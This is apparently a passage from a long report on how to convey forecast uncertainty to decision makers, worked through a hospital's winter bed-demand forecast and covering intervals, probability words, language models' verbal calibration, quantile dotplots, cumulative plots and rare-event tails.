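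Rinne and Mazzocco checked whether each student's three answers best fitted a bell curve, a more sharply peaked curve or a flat distribution in which every value is equally likely. With the 95% interval, the flat shape fitted best for 94 of the 194 students and the bell curve for only 38. With the 60% interval, the flat shape fitted best for 32 and the bell curve for 79. Many individual classifications are unreliable because each is based on only three answers, but the trend across the four intervals is strong.

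The flat distributions fitted for the 95% interval were on average 24.4 inches wide, almost exactly the width of the interval. These students in effect treated the interval as the full range of possible values, all equally likely. They underestimated the chance of being within 6 inches of the average by about 20 percentage points.

Mathematical skill did not prevent this. With the 95% interval, the flat shape fitted best for 52% of the group with the highest test scores and 35% of the group with the lowest. But Joslyn and Savelli's review cites an experiment with charts in which most people assumed something like a bell curve, and the less numerate assumed a flatter shape. An advisor should therefore expect both kinds of reader and can't easily predict which one it has.

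Neither shape fits the hospital's forecast. A reader who centres a bell curve on the range of 85 to 157 beds puts the middle at 121, while the forecast's median is 104. The table compares the two kinds of reader with the advisor's distribution. The last row is for a reader who receives two ranges, 96 to 117 beds with a 50% chance and 85 to 157 with a 90% chance, and spreads the probability evenly between neighbouring bounds.

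| What the reader assumes | Median | 80% quantile | Chance above 121 | Chance above 150 | Chance above 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The advisor's distribution | 104 | 125 | 22% | 7.7% | 4% |
| A bell centred on 121 | 121 | 139 | 50% | 9.3% | 3.7% |
| A flat shape from 85 to 157 | 121 | 143 | 50% | 9.7% | 0% |
| Two ranges, evenly filled | 106 | 127 | 23% | 8.4% | under 5% |

Both readers who see only a single range estimate the chance of a peak above 150 beds fairly well, because 150 is close to the upper bound, whose probability they know. But they overestimate the chances in the middle of the range. Both think a peak above 121 beds is as likely as not, when the true chance is about one in five. If a missing bed costs a hospital four times as much as a spare one, the hospital should staff 125 beds. The reader who assumes a bell curve would staff 139, which raises the average cost by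 about 7%. The reader who assumes a flat shape also rules out a peak of 160 beds, which the advisor expects in one winter out of 25.

Adding the median to the single range helps less than one might expect. A reader who knows that the median is 104 and the 95% quantile is 157, and spreads the probability evenly between them, still puts the 80% quantile at 139. Adding a second range works better because it marks where the ordinary winters end. Rinne and Mazzocco also found that people read moderate intervals more accurately than very wide ones, which supports adding the second range. Fan charts and box plots show nested ranges, which may be one reason they beat the plain range in the Bank's experiment. However, none of these experiments tested whether people combine two ranges in the way the table assumes.

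Each range needs its own probability. Løhre and Teigen (2017), in *Probabilities Associated with Precise and Vague Forecasts*, note that a more precise forecast is logically less likely to contain the outcome. A forecast of "96 to 117 beds" will be wrong in about half of winters, even though it sounds better than a wider range.

### "Likely", "unlikely" and "possible"

A word gives the reader even less information. In studies that Joslyn and Savelli review, people took "likely" to mean anything from 50% to 99%. "Possible" is worse because its meanings fall into two clusters, one around 5% and another around 55%. Suppose the advisor writes that a new flu strain is "possible" and would bring a 31% chance of a peak above 150 beds. A reader who takes "possible" to mean 5% would calculate about a 1.5% chance that the strain causes such a peak, and one who takes it to mean 55% would calculate about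 17%, while the advisor's own figure is 7.7%.

Whether the advisor describes the event or its opposite also affects the probability people infer. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) uses average human readings from a 1990 synthesis of 20 studies. The average readings of "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%, rather than the 100% expected if the words were mirror images. Suppose one manager hears that a peak above 150 beds is "unlikely" and another hears that a peak at or below 150 is "likely". If both use the average readings, the second manager will put the chance of exceeding 150 beds 15 points higher than the first. For "probable" and "improbable", the gap is 16 points.

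Grounds cites a sample in which 30% of people preferred words to numbers, finding words easier and more personal. An advisor can give both. Joslyn and Savelli's review describes a bus-arrival experiment in which one group read messages such as "Very good chance (about 85%) of arriving 7 minutes from now or later". People with uncertainty information chose better times to be at the stop than people with a single arrival time. At some probability levels, this text did about as well as the best charts, which showed dots or cumulative probabilities. No group saw the words without the percentage, so the experiment can't show how much the number added. In other experiments from Joslyn's laboratory, numbers conveyed likelihood better than words did.

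A percentage can mislead too if the message doesn't say what it is a percentage of. Most participants in a recent German study took a 30% chance of rain to mean rain in 30% of the area or for 30% of the time. A manager could likewise take "a 7.7% chance of needing more than 150 beds" to mean that 7.7% of winter days will be that busy. The wording "in about one winter in 13, the busiest day will need more than 150 beds" rules out that reading. The important part is naming what is being counted. Grounds reports that counts work better than percentages when people compare several risks, but that the two work equally well when people decide from a single forecast.

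### When a language model chooses the word

An AI advisor adds another possible mismatch, because the probability it expresses as "unlikely" may differ from the one its reader infers. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to assign a number from 0 to 100 to eleven words and phrases, ten times each. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, and their numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" agreed with people's. Their numbers for the other expressions were somewhat higher on average. The largest gap was for "possible", at about 51% for the models and about 37% for people.

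The models also assigned higher probabilities to "unlikely" and "improbable" than people did. If a model uses "unlikely" for a higher chance than its reader assumes, the reader will underestimate the risk. The gap was about 2 points larger for negative words than for positive ones, but the evidence for that difference is borderline, and the difference disappeared when the models had to explain their answers. The human readings come from studies published by 1990, so part of the gap could reflect changes in how people use the words.

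Petridis and colleagues also had models turn a number into a word and then, in a separate query, turn the word back into a number. GPT-5.5 missed the original number by 4.5 points on average and Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6. Always answering 50 would miss by 25 on average, and four small models did worse than that. Newer versions have since replaced the best of these models and may well do better. But the error is partly due to the limited vocabulary, since a model with only 15 expressions for the numbers from 0 to 100 has to use the same expression for different numbers. The hospital's 4% chance of a peak above 160 beds and its 7.7% chance of a peak above 150 would probably both become "very unlikely", although the second chance is nearly twice the first.

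A forecast distribution requires words for its spread as well. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested nine models on this. They created 100 distributions for the probability of an event, such as a flood or a cancer diagnosis, and gave the models 100 random draws from each. The models had to choose one of seven expressions for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how uncertain the prediction was. They mostly chose the same words when they saw the same input again. But they were less good at keeping the words in order, so that a stronger word always went with a larger number, and they were much worse at this for uncertainty than for likelihood. (Cerda-Mardini and colleagues call this ordering calibration, but it doesn't involve checking forecasts against outcomes.)

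Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also gave the models the most likely value and a measure of how concentrated the distribution was, so the models did not have to estimate either. The subject matter then had less influence on the choice of words, but the ordering problem remained, so arithmetic was not the main obstacle.

The scoring may partly explain the poor result for uncertainty, because it penalised models for leaving any of the seven expressions unused. Even the widest distributions in the test were fairly narrow, with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, so a sensible speaker might never call a prediction "completely uncertain" and would lose marks for not using the phrase. Seven of the nine models were also small, with 32 billion parameters or fewer.

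Models can also misread other people's words, which matters if an AI advisor summarises a colleague's forecast for the manager. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work by Belem and colleagues, who found that a model gives the same expression a higher number when it considers the statement true than when it doesn't, and that this bias is much larger than in people. If a virologist writes that a new strain is "likely", an advisor that considers it unlikely may pass on too low a figure. The advisor can avoid this by asking the virologist for a percentage.

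## Which displays let people find probabilities nobody marked, and act on them?

A range gives only one or two probabilities and the reader has to guess the others, whereas a chart of the whole forecast distribution contains them all. If the health ministry asks in November about 150 beds, a number nobody mentioned in September, the manager can go back to the chart and find the chance of exceeding it. How well that works depends on whether the manager has to judge an area, read a height or count, and on what the manager does with the answer.

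### Four ways to draw the hospital's winter

A density plot shows the curve with the tall hump at 100 beds and the low shoulder to the right. Probability is the area under the curve, so to find the chance of a peak above 150 beds, the manager has to compare the area to the right of 150 with the whole. The area to the right is roughly a triangle, 35 beds wide and a seventh as tall as the hump. It is easy to see that this is small, but much harder to tell whether it is 4%, 8% or 12% of the total.

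A cumulative plot shows probabilities as heights instead of areas. To find the chance of needing more than 150 beds, the manager finds 150 on the horizontal axis, goes up to the curve, reads about 92% on the vertical axis and subtracts that from 100%. Some designers flip the curve so that it starts at 100% and falls, which lets the manager read the answer, about 8%, directly. The shape of the distribution is harder to see in a cumulative plot, because the ordinary winters become a steep stretch around 100 beds and the flu winters a long, gentle slope.

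A quantile dotplot lets the reader count. Kay, Kola and colleagues, in *When (ish) is My Bus?*, introduced it in 2016 for bus forecasts on phone screens. To make one with 20 dots, the advisor cuts the distribution into 20 equally likely slices and puts a dot in the middle of each, which means at the 2.5% quantile, the 7.5% quantile and so on up to 97.5%. Dots that land close together go in a stack. Turned on its side, the hospital's plot looks like this:

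| Peak demand (beds) | Dots, each worth 5% |
|---|---|
| 80 to 90 | ●● |
| 90 to 100 | ●●●●●● |
| 100 to 110 | ●●●●● |
| 110 to 120 | ●● |
| 120 to 130 | ●● |
| 130 to 140 | |
| 140 to 150 | ● |
| 150 to 160 | ● |
| 160 to 170 | ● |

Two of the 20 dots lie above 150 beds, so the manager reads a 10% chance where the advisor's figure is 7.7%. Counting the dots beyond a threshold rounds the advisor's figure to the nearest 5%, so the error is never more than 2.5 points. But the reading can change abruptly. One of the two dots sits at 150.5 beds, so raising the threshold to 151 cuts the reading to 5%, while the advisor's figure falls only to 7.3%. With 50 dots, four lie above 150, which gives a reading of 8%.

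The manager can also choose a number of beds by counting dots from the right. A manager who accepts running out one winter in twenty leaves one dot uncovered, which means staffing between 151 and 166 beds (the exact answer is 157).

The row in the table is empty because of rounding. The advisor gives a 4.9% chance to a peak between 130 and 140 beds, but the nearest dots fall just outside that range. A reader could easily conclude that such a winter can't happen. Hullman and Christiansen describe a similar mistake in *How to Get Better at Embracing Unknowns*. When a hurricane map shows several possible paths, many people think damage is more likely along a drawn path than in the space between two of them.

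Kay and colleagues put the dots at quantiles because random draws would give a different picture each time. If sets of twenty winters were drawn at random from the hospital's distribution, about one set in five would have no winters above 150 beds, and about one in 16 would have four or more.

A hypothetical outcome plot also has this randomness, but spreads it over time. It is an animation in which each frame shows one winter drawn from the distribution, perhaps 97 beds, then 108, then 152, and the viewer judges how often the number goes above 150. Hullman and Christiansen point out that the frames must pass fast enough for the viewer to see plenty of them but slowly enough to register each one. At two frames a second, one viewer in five will watch for ten seconds without seeing a winter above 150. Estimating the chance to within about 4 percentage points either way would take a minute and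 a half of careful counting. The advantage of the animation is that each frame can show several linked quantities at once, such as the flu and the beds.

### Reading off a probability

Research on these displays goes back at least to 1987, when Ibrekk and Morgan compared nine of them in *Graphical communication of uncertain quantities to non-technical people*. They asked well-educated people with little or no technical training to estimate the mean of an uncertain quantity, the chance that it would exceed a given value, and the chance that it would fall between two values. With snowfall forecasts, for example, they asked for the chance of more than 2 inches, or of between 2 and 12.

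No display was best for all of these questions. Cumulative plots on their own badly misled some people about the mean, probably because, as Kay and colleagues suggest, nothing on the curve corresponds to it. On the hospital's curve, the mean of 110 beds is at a height of 65%. A reader who takes the value at 50% gets the median, 104 beds.

People with a rusty knowledge of statistics did no better than people with none, and even those with a sound basic knowledge did worse than Ibrekk and Morgan would have liked. Pending further experiments, Ibrekk and Morgan recommended drawing a cumulative plot directly above a density plot, on the same horizontal scale, with the mean marked on both. This still looks like a reasonable design for the hospital, since the manager could see the shoulder in the lower curve and read its probability from the upper one.

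The quantile dotplot is a later attempt to get both from one picture. Kay and colleagues tested it on 541 people, nine in ten of whom already used OneBusAway, a phone app that predicts bus arrivals. In one situation, the participant was waiting for a bus and wanted coffee, and had to give the chance that the bus would come within ten minutes. Each participant went through four such situations, each with a different display and a short tutorial. The displays were a density plot, a dotplot with 20 dots, a dotplot with 100 dots, and a plot of 50 thin stripes that are closer together where arrival is more likely.

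On average, answers were slightly too high by similar amounts with all four displays, but their spread differed. When the true chance was 50%, the standard deviation of the answers was about 11 percentage points with 20 dots, 13 with the density plot, 13 with 100 dots and 16 with stripes. The spread with the density plot was 1.15 times that with 20 dots (plausible range 1.04 to 1.26).

So a plot that can show only multiples of 5% beat one that can show every whole percentage. Kay and colleagues think this is because people recognise groups of up to about five objects at a glance, and the stacks in a 20-dot plot are seldom taller than that. With 100 dots, people probably stop counting and judge the area, as they would with a density plot. Rounding to the nearest 5% adds an error of at most 2.5 percentage points, and the typical misreading was several times larger. Counting is also easiest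 at the edges of the plot, where there are few dots. That helps a manager who worries about bad winters, as long as they are likely enough to get a dot.

Participants also had some idea of when they had misread the 20-dot plot. Their more confident answers tended to be more accurate, though the correlation between confidence and error was weak (−0.18). The other displays showed no such link. Confidence was also higher with the 20-dot plot than with any other display (81 out of 100, against 73 for the next highest).

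### Catching a bus for money

People can read a probability correctly and still make a bad decision, so Fernandes, Walls and colleagues paid people for their decisions in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (2018).

Some participants imagined watching television at home before catching a bus to brunch. They saw a forecast of the bus's arrival and chose when to be at the stop. They earned 8 coins for each minute at home and 14 for each minute at brunch, and lost 14 for each minute waiting at the stop. Other participants had a festival or a museum instead of television, with different rates. After each decision, the computer drew an arrival time from the forecast distribution and reported the outcome. Each participant made 40 decisions, with the same display and rates throughout, and received a small cash bonus based on their coins.

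Because a good decision can still end in a missed bus, Fernandes and colleagues scored each choice by its average payoff over all the possible arrival times, as a percentage of the payoff from the best possible choice. The analysis covered 408 people and ten kinds of display. By the last round, people who saw 50 dots reached 97% of the optimum, 5 percentage points more than people who saw only a single predicted time (the plausible range was 2 to 8 points). Their scores were also more consistent, with a standard deviation of about 3 points, 4 points lower than with the single time.

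Flipped cumulative plots did almost as well, which is surprising given their reputation for being hard to read. They did better than density plots and intervals, which many designers consider simpler. The question may have suited them, because the height of a flipped cumulative plot at any minute is the chance of still catching the bus.

Decisions made with the best displays also improved with practice, by about 5 points over the 40 rounds. A hospital manager plans for one winter a year and gets one outcome to learn from, so the early rounds are probably a better guide to what would happen in a hospital than the last round.

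Three groups each read a sentence giving a single probability of 99%, 85% or 60%. Joslyn and Savelli's review, which describes this experiment, gives the 85% message as "very good chance (about 85%)". People who read the 99% or 60% version made decisions almost as good as people who saw 20 dots. Those who read the 85% version did little better than people given no uncertainty information. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that people treat 85% as nearly as safe as 99%, but add their own safety margin when the figure is as low as 60%. They had not predicted this result, and they see no reason why 60% or 99% would always be the better choice.

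A sentence that states one probability helps only the readers whose stakes call for that probability. A hospital that needs the 80% quantile can't get it from "There is a 95% chance that 157 beds will be enough", but it could get a fair estimate from the dots by finding the number of beds that leaves four dots uncovered.

### Charts that people like

Bus riders rated the density plot 66 out of 100 for visual appeal and the 20-dot plot 43, although they read the dots more accurately. Kay and colleagues don't know whether the dots scored lower because they looked busy or because they were unfamiliar. A few riders didn't want any information about uncertainty, because they would then have to blame themselves instead of the app for a missed bus.

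Ratings were no better a guide in an experiment with seasonal flu forecasts. The 301 participants, recruited online, advised imaginary friends on four decisions, including how many patients with mild illnesses a hospital manager should move elsewhere before the flu peaked. Each participant used one display for all four. Those with a bar chart scored an average of 6.0 out of 8 for reading off the relevant value and its range, compared with 5.5 for a tree map, which shows probabilities as rectangles of different sizes, 5.3 for a density plot and 4.6 for a 90% interval.

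These scores were practically unrelated to participants' confidence in their advice or to how helpful they found the display. Participants who called their display familiar scored lower than those who didn't, and participants who reported a medical background scored 1.7 points lower than the rest.

Some people who claimed a medical background may have answered carelessly, so their worse results are weak evidence that medical training makes people worse at reading forecasts. A third of this online sample claimed a medical background, and they also finished faster. Someone rushing through a survey for the fee might tick "extremely familiar" and "medical background" without much thought. The pattern remained after removing the 20 people who had failed an attention check, but that check may not have caught everyone.

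### What would someone earn without looking?

To judge how good 97% of the optimum is, one needs to know how well a person could do while ignoring the display. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) provides a way to calculate this.

In the hospital example, suppose the advisor learns each October whether the new strain has arrived, and draws its forecast accordingly. A temporary ward costs 10 units, and a peak above 150 beds without the ward costs 100, so opening the ward is worthwhile when the chance of such a peak is above 10%. A manager who never looks at the forecast but knows the long-run chance of 7.7% does best by never opening the ward. This costs an average of 7.7 units per winter, which Wu and colleagues call the rational baseline.

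A manager who uses the forecast perfectly opens the ward only when the strain has arrived, since the chance of a peak above 150 is then 31%. This costs 10 units in one winter out of four, or 2.5 on average, which is the rational benchmark. The difference of 5.2 units is the most that any display of the forecast can be worth to this manager.

Real managers do worse than the benchmark, and the reasons can differ. One group might not understand the chart and open the ward in a random half of winters, losing about 8.9 units on average. Another might exaggerate, putting the chance at 60% when the strain has arrived and 20% when it hasn't, and so open the ward every winter and lose 10 units.

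The exaggerators' answers separate the two kinds of winter perfectly, even though their chart is worse when judged by cost alone. Anyone who kept a record would learn to open the ward when the exaggerators answer "60%" but not when they answer "20%", and following that rule would lower the cost to 2.5. A record wouldn't help the managers who choose at random, because their choices have nothing to do with the flu.

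Wu and colleagues work out what people would have earned if someone had translated their answers in this way, and call it the calibrated score. With everything expressed as a payoff, so that higher is better, the shortfall then splits into two parts:

belief loss = (benchmark − calibrated score) / (benchmark − baseline)

optimization loss = (calibrated score − actual score) / (benchmark − baseline)

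Belief loss measures the information in the chart that the reader's answers don't reflect. Optimization loss measures what the reader lost by badly using the information the answers do reflect. The exaggerators have no belief loss and an optimization loss of 144%, which exceeds 100% because they end up worse off than if they had never looked at the chart. A better chart would do little for them, but advice on when to open the ward would help a great deal.

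The split works only if people give answers more detailed than yes or no. If a researcher recorded only whether the exaggerators opened the ward, the recorded action would be the same every winter, and the researcher would wrongly conclude from the calculation that the exaggerators had learned nothing from the chart.

### Small differences between displays

Wu and colleagues applied this benchmark to the bus experiment and found a high baseline. The table shows the average payoff per decision for someone who ignores the display and always goes to the stop at the same well-chosen time.

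| Situation | Coins without looking | Most coins possible | Share of the optimum without looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brunch | 1,079 | 1,172 | 92.1% |
| Festival | 768 | 852 | 90.1% |
| Museum | 1,850 | 1,919 | 96.4% |

This makes 97% of the optimum less impressive, but a lead of 5 points more impressive. In the brunch situation, looking at the display could add only 8 points, so a 5-point lead is more than half of the possible gain. In the museum situation, it could add less than 4 points, so a 5-point lead is possible only if people shown the single predicted time did worse than someone who never looked.

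A small difference between displays can therefore mean that the displays hardly differ, or that the task gave them little room to differ. Multiplying the stakes by ten wouldn't change that percentage, but a different task could. The hospital's ward decision leaves much more room, because a manager who uses the forecast perfectly pays less than a third of what a manager who ignores it pays.

With so little room for the displays to differ, their ranking also depends on the analysis. Wu and colleagues averaged over all the rounds instead of using only the last, and treated the three situations separately. The sentence with 60% came first for brunch and the festival, and the sentence with 85%, which had looked poor before, came first for the museum. The 50-dot plot came fourth out of ten for brunch and the festival, and eighth for the museum. Wu and colleagues could not reproduce the original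 payoffs exactly, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Participants also had little financial reason to study their displays. Over all 40 decisions, using the forecast perfectly earned less than 30 cents more than ignoring it, and in the museum situation the gain was about 4 cents. If better decisions had paid more, participants might have made better use of the richer displays, or the differences between displays might have disappeared.

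The bus experiment is therefore decent evidence that people can use dots and cumulative plots, but weak evidence that these work better than a well-chosen sentence. This criticism doesn't affect the finding that people read 20 dots more precisely than a density plot, because that finding doesn't depend on payoffs.

In the brunch situation, participants' choices reflected more than 80% of the useful information in the forecasts, whatever the display. The figure was above 60% in the other two situations, except in the festival situation for people shown only a single departure time, where it was 47%. Most of the loss came from using the information badly. People with cumulative plots made the best use of what they had learned, and people with intervals made the worst.

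The test behind the 47% may understate how much a single number leaves out. Each bus forecast had a different central value, so a perfect reasoner could have recognised the entire distribution from the single time. Nobody could do that with the hospital's "110 beds", which fits a narrow forecast as well as a wide one.

### Knowing the chance and still choosing badly

People can also decide well while giving the wrong probability, as Wu and colleagues found when they reanalysed a fantasy sports experiment by Kale and colleagues. Participants saw forecasts of a team's score with and without a new player, shown as dotplots, density plots, 95% intervals or hypothetical outcome plots. They decided whether the player was worth the fee and estimated the chance that the team would score more with the player than without. The player was worth the fee if hiring them raised the team's chance of winning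 from 50% to at least 81.5%.

Participants' decisions earned close to the maximum, but they would have earned noticeably less by acting on their own estimates. The calibrated score for those estimates was high, so people had taken in much of the information but had trouble turning it into a number. Wu and colleagues note that the estimate was harder to read from the charts than the chance of winning, and participants earned nothing for accurate estimates.

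In this reanalysis, dotplots had the lowest belief loss. Hypothetical outcome plots, which are animated, had the highest, possibly because people stop watching too soon. Earlier work found that animations worked better than error bars in other tasks, such as judging how reliably one quantity exceeds another. Animation seems a poor choice for a manager who glances at a slide, and a better one for someone willing to keep watching.

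The hospital manager might be right to open the temporary ward but still tell the finance director the wrong probability that it will be needed. The finance director, who may have a different threshold for acting, would then base a decision on that number.

Some decisions need arithmetic on top of the probability, and there a cumulative plot does less well. Kayongo, Hullman and Hartline (2025), in *Behavioral Study of Dashboard Mechanisms*, had 704 people sell an item in competition with a computer. The item cost each seller 85 coins and the lower bid won, so the average payoff from a bid was

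(bid − 85) × chance of winning with that bid.

One group saw a flipped cumulative plot, which showed the chance of winning for every possible bid, and had to do the multiplication to get average payoffs themselves. The other groups saw average payoffs that Kayongo and colleagues had already calculated, either as curves for three example sellers with different costs or as a coloured grid.

The payoff displays led to significantly better bids, but even the best group earned only about 64% of the optimum. All three groups earned less than a perfect reasoner would have earned with no display, knowing only what kinds of competition to expect. Most people bid a little above their cost and hardly changed their bid when the forecast changed. Practising with payoffs that involved no luck improved their bids during the practice, but the improvement vanished as soon as payoffs depended on luck again.

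Some participants wrote that they had recognised the best bid but deliberately bid lower to win more often. The benchmark counts this as a mistake, although it may be a preference. If a hospital manager staffs 170 beds when 157 is best under the stated costs, a researcher who sees only the number of beds can't tell whether the manager misused the forecast or cares more about turned-away patients than those costs suggest.

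Because the payoff displays had an advantage, the advisor could give the manager a second chart that plots the average cost of staffing each number of beds, with one curve for each of several cost ratios. The lowest point of each curve would mark the best number of beds for that ratio. The manager would no longer have to combine probabilities with costs, but would still need the dotplot or the cumulative plot to answer the ministry's question about 150 beds.

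### Which experiments asked something unforeseen?

Several of these experiments, including those on snowfall, coffee and buses, asked about values that nobody had marked on the chart. But the designers knew in advance that readers would face such questions. Before designing anything, Kay and colleagues surveyed 172 riders about what they wanted to know, and the dotplot was meant for exactly the kind of question the researchers then asked. A good result therefore shows that readers can move to a new threshold, but not how they would cope with a new kind of question.

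Ibrekk and Morgan asked people three kinds of question about the same displays. The weakness of cumulative plots showed up only in answers about the mean, so asking just for the chance of exceeding a value would not have revealed it.

The bus experiment used three payoff schemes, and its dots weren't tailored to any of them. An advisor who doesn't know what a missing bed costs is in a similar position. However, each participant kept the same scheme for all 40 rounds, so nobody had to look for a different quantile on a familiar chart, as the hospital manager must if the ministry starts paying for spare beds.

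The fantasy sports estimate is the closest example of a question the charts didn't suit. People had to compare two distributions, but the charts made it easier to see each one separately. Their answers were poor, and because nobody was paid for them, we can't tell how much of that was due to the difficulty of the question rather than a lack of effort.

Hullman argues in *Why Evaluating Uncertainty Visualization is Error Prone* that researchers across the field have trouble choosing the right question to test a display. Someone who wants to know which of two buses will probably come first can compare the two central values and ignore the rest of the chart. If the question is how likely a particular bus is to come first, the answer also depends on the spread. Even then, a reader may answer correctly by using a shortcut that happens to work for that example, so one right answer is weak evidence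 that the reader understands the distribution.

As one remedy, Hullman recommends checking whether a reader's answers fit together. A researcher could ask the hospital manager separately for the chance of a peak at or below 125 beds, between 125 and 150, and above 150. The advisor's figures are about 80%, 12% and 8%. A manager who answers 70%, 30% and 20% may have made a plausible guess each time, but the answers add up to 120%, so the manager can't have a single distribution in mind.

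Hullman also singles out an experiment by Tak and colleagues, who asked readers for probabilities at nine different points and used the answers to reconstruct the distribution each reader had in mind. Few other researchers have done this. The method would suit the hospital well, because once a researcher has the manager's whole distribution, they can work out how far off the manager's probability would be for any threshold the ministry names.

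## How can rare, extreme outcomes be conveyed?

Peaks above 150 or 160 beds are unusual, but most managers will see one in a long career. Suppose the ministry asks instead about 180 beds, the point at which the hospital would have to send intensive-care patients to other cities. The advisor puts the chance of a peak above 180 at 0.57%, or about one winter in 175, and outcomes this rare are the first thing most ways of conveying a forecast leave out.

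| Peak demand | Advisor's distribution | Bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation | Plot with 20 dots | Plot with 50 dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 150 beds | 7.7% | 3.3% | 10% | 8% |
| Above 160 beds | 4.0% | 1.1% | 5% | 4% |
| Above 180 beds | 0.57% | 0.07% | no dots | no dots |

A manager who assumes a bell curve will misjudge the chance of needing more than 150 beds by a factor of 2.3, and the chance of needing more than 180 by a factor of almost 9. A dot plot works well up to its highest dot, which is at 166 beds with 20 dots and at 175 with 50. It would take 88 dots to put one above 180, which is probably too many to count.

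Whether this matters depends on the stakes. Suppose a contract to reserve beds in a private clinic costs 1 unit, and being without it costs 500 units if the winter goes above 180. The contract is then worth buying if the chance of such a winter is more than 0.2%. A manager who knows the advisor's figure would sign, but one who assumed a bell curve or saw no dots above 180 would not.

Statistical training doesn't reliably stop people from underestimating uncertainty. In *Econometrics and decision making*, Soyer and Hogarth gave 257 academic economists the standard output of a regression, which estimates how one quantity depends on another, and asked them how outcomes would be spread for known values of the input. Many underestimated the uncertainty. *Providing information for decision making* adds that forecasters often don't realise how little statistical intuition their audience has.

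### Stating the tail in numbers

An advisor can give the chance of exceeding a few thresholds, such as 150, 160 and 180 beds. The best evidence for this so far is the road-salt experiment, but salting was worthwhile there at a 17% chance, so we can learn little from it about chances below 1%.

A short list of thresholds also covers the values between them fairly well. A manager who averages the chances for 160 and 180 beds gets 2.3% for 170 beds, compared with the advisor's 1.7%. The manager can't estimate chances beyond the last threshold this way, so the list should extend past the highest number of beds anyone currently plans for.

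The advisor can also give extreme quantiles. *Visualizing Risk* (Gresh, Deleris and Gasparini, 2012) uses the example of a trip to the airport, where the 95% quantile of the travel time may matter much more than the average. The hospital's 99% quantile is 175 beds. Readers may mistake this figure for a maximum, as many of Rinne and Mazzocco's students did with the ends of a 95% interval.

Neither format shows the manager how bad things get once demand passes the stated number, but the average outcome beyond a quantile does. In the worst 5% of winters, peak demand is above 157 beds and averages 168, so a hospital with 157 beds would be short by 11 on average. If a neighbouring hospital also closed in the worst fifth of those winters and sent 60 more patients, the 95% quantile would stay at 157, but the average beyond it would rise to 180. The average is therefore useful alongside the quantile,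 although a reader could easily confuse the two. A sentence such as "if 157 beds are not enough, expect to be about 11 short" is probably safer than giving 168 alone.

### Once in 25 years, 1 in 25, or 40 in 1,000

Engineers often describe floods by their return period, the average time between events of at least that size. A peak above 160 beds, with a 4% chance each winter, has a return period of 25 years. If winters are independent, the chance is still 4% in the winter after such a peak, and the chance of at least one in the next ten winters is 34%. But a manager who has just had such a winter may take the return period to mean that the next one is decades away.

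People also forget events with long return periods. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) cites research on 1,300 settlements that had suffered major floods, where people moved back towards the river in the second generation. And a return period is an average over all kinds of years. Once a laboratory confirms the new strain, the hospital's chance of a peak above 180 beds rises from one in 175 to one in 44.

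An AI advisor should give the chance of an extreme outcome over the period the decision covers. A manager staffing one winter needs to know that demand has a 0.57% chance of exceeding 180 that winter. A board deciding on a new wing that will last 20 years needs to know the chance that demand will exceed 180 at least once in that time, which is 11% if the chance each winter stays the same.

"1 in X" is compact, but a larger X means a smaller risk, so a reader has to divide to compare 1 in 13 with 1 in 175. Psychologists have also found that people perceive a medical risk as somewhat larger when it is written as "1 in 200" than as "5 in 1,000", though later work suggests that the effect is small. A common denominator avoids both problems. For example, out of 1,000 winters, the advisor expects 77 with a peak above 150 beds, 40 above 160 and 6 above 180. This fits Grounds's conclusion that counts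 help most when people compare several risks.

Fact boxes, short tables that some health researchers use to show benefits and harms, work this way. Hertwig and Wulff discuss one for the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Of 10,000 vaccinated children, 2 to 16 have a seizure brought on by fever. Among 10,000 people exposed to rubella at a certain stage of pregnancy, the virus harms 320 to 1,800 unborn children without the vaccine and 3 to 54 with it. Hertwig and Wulff expect a parent who reads only about the seizures to give them too much weight. A parent who reads about both risks probably gives both extra weight, so the seizures no longer stand out. This is an extrapolation from experiments with gambles, not a test on parents.

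For the hospital, it suggests presenting the risk of a shortage alongside how often beds would go unused. If the hospital staffs 180 beds, it will run short in 6 winters out of 1,000, but in 960 of the 1,000, at least 20 beds will be empty even on the busiest day.

People judge a risk to be more likely when they see it broken down into its components. Listing a new strain, a burst pipe, a strike and a failed vaccine as ways to exceed 180 beds may therefore raise the manager's estimate even though the forecast hasn't changed. The advisor can limit this effect by giving the total chance of exceeding 180 beds along with the list.

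Comparisons with familiar risks have a similar problem, because people often misjudge the familiar risk. Gresh and colleagues explain that people overestimate causes of death that make the news, such as homicides and plane crashes, and react more strongly to hazards that seem catastrophic or out of control. An advisor that compares a bed shortage to a plane crash brings in the reader's fear of flying. Playing cards avoid much of this problem. A peak above 150 beds is almost exactly as likely as drawing an ace from a full pack. A peak above 180 is about as likely as drawing an ace, putting it back, shuffling and drawing an ace again.

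### Enlarging the tail on a chart

On a flipped cumulative plot 10 centimetres tall, the curve at 180 beds is about half a millimetre above the axis. The bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation is less than a tenth of a millimetre above it, so nobody could tell the two forecasts apart. If the vertical axis instead gives equal space to each tenfold drop, from 100% to 10% to 1% to 0.1%, the curves are about 3 centimetres apart. But a reader who expects ordinary spacing will badly overestimate small chances, for example by reading a point two-thirds of the way down as 33% when it stands for 1%.

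Alternatively, the advisor can draw a second dotplot for only the worst 5% of winters. With 20 dots, each now stands for one winter in 400, and two of them lie above 180 beds. The manager can count dots as before, but a manager who misses the heading will think that demand goes above 180 in one winter out of ten. Many of Savelli and Joslyn's participants ignored a key right next to the forecast, so I would print the chance, 1 in 200, beside the dots.

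### Drawing winters from the forecast

Some researchers would let people sample outcomes instead of reading about them, on the theory that people are good at tracking how often things happen even if they are poor at reasoning with probabilities. Hogarth and Soyer (2010), in *Experiencing simulated outcomes*, gave people seven well-known probability problems, with and without a simulation that produced outcomes one after another. A second experiment asked for investment decisions based on a regression. In both, even participants with no statistical training gave accurate answers after using the simulation, and many preferred it. *Communicating forecasts* (2015) reports similar results and recommends that forecasters give decision makers simulation models.

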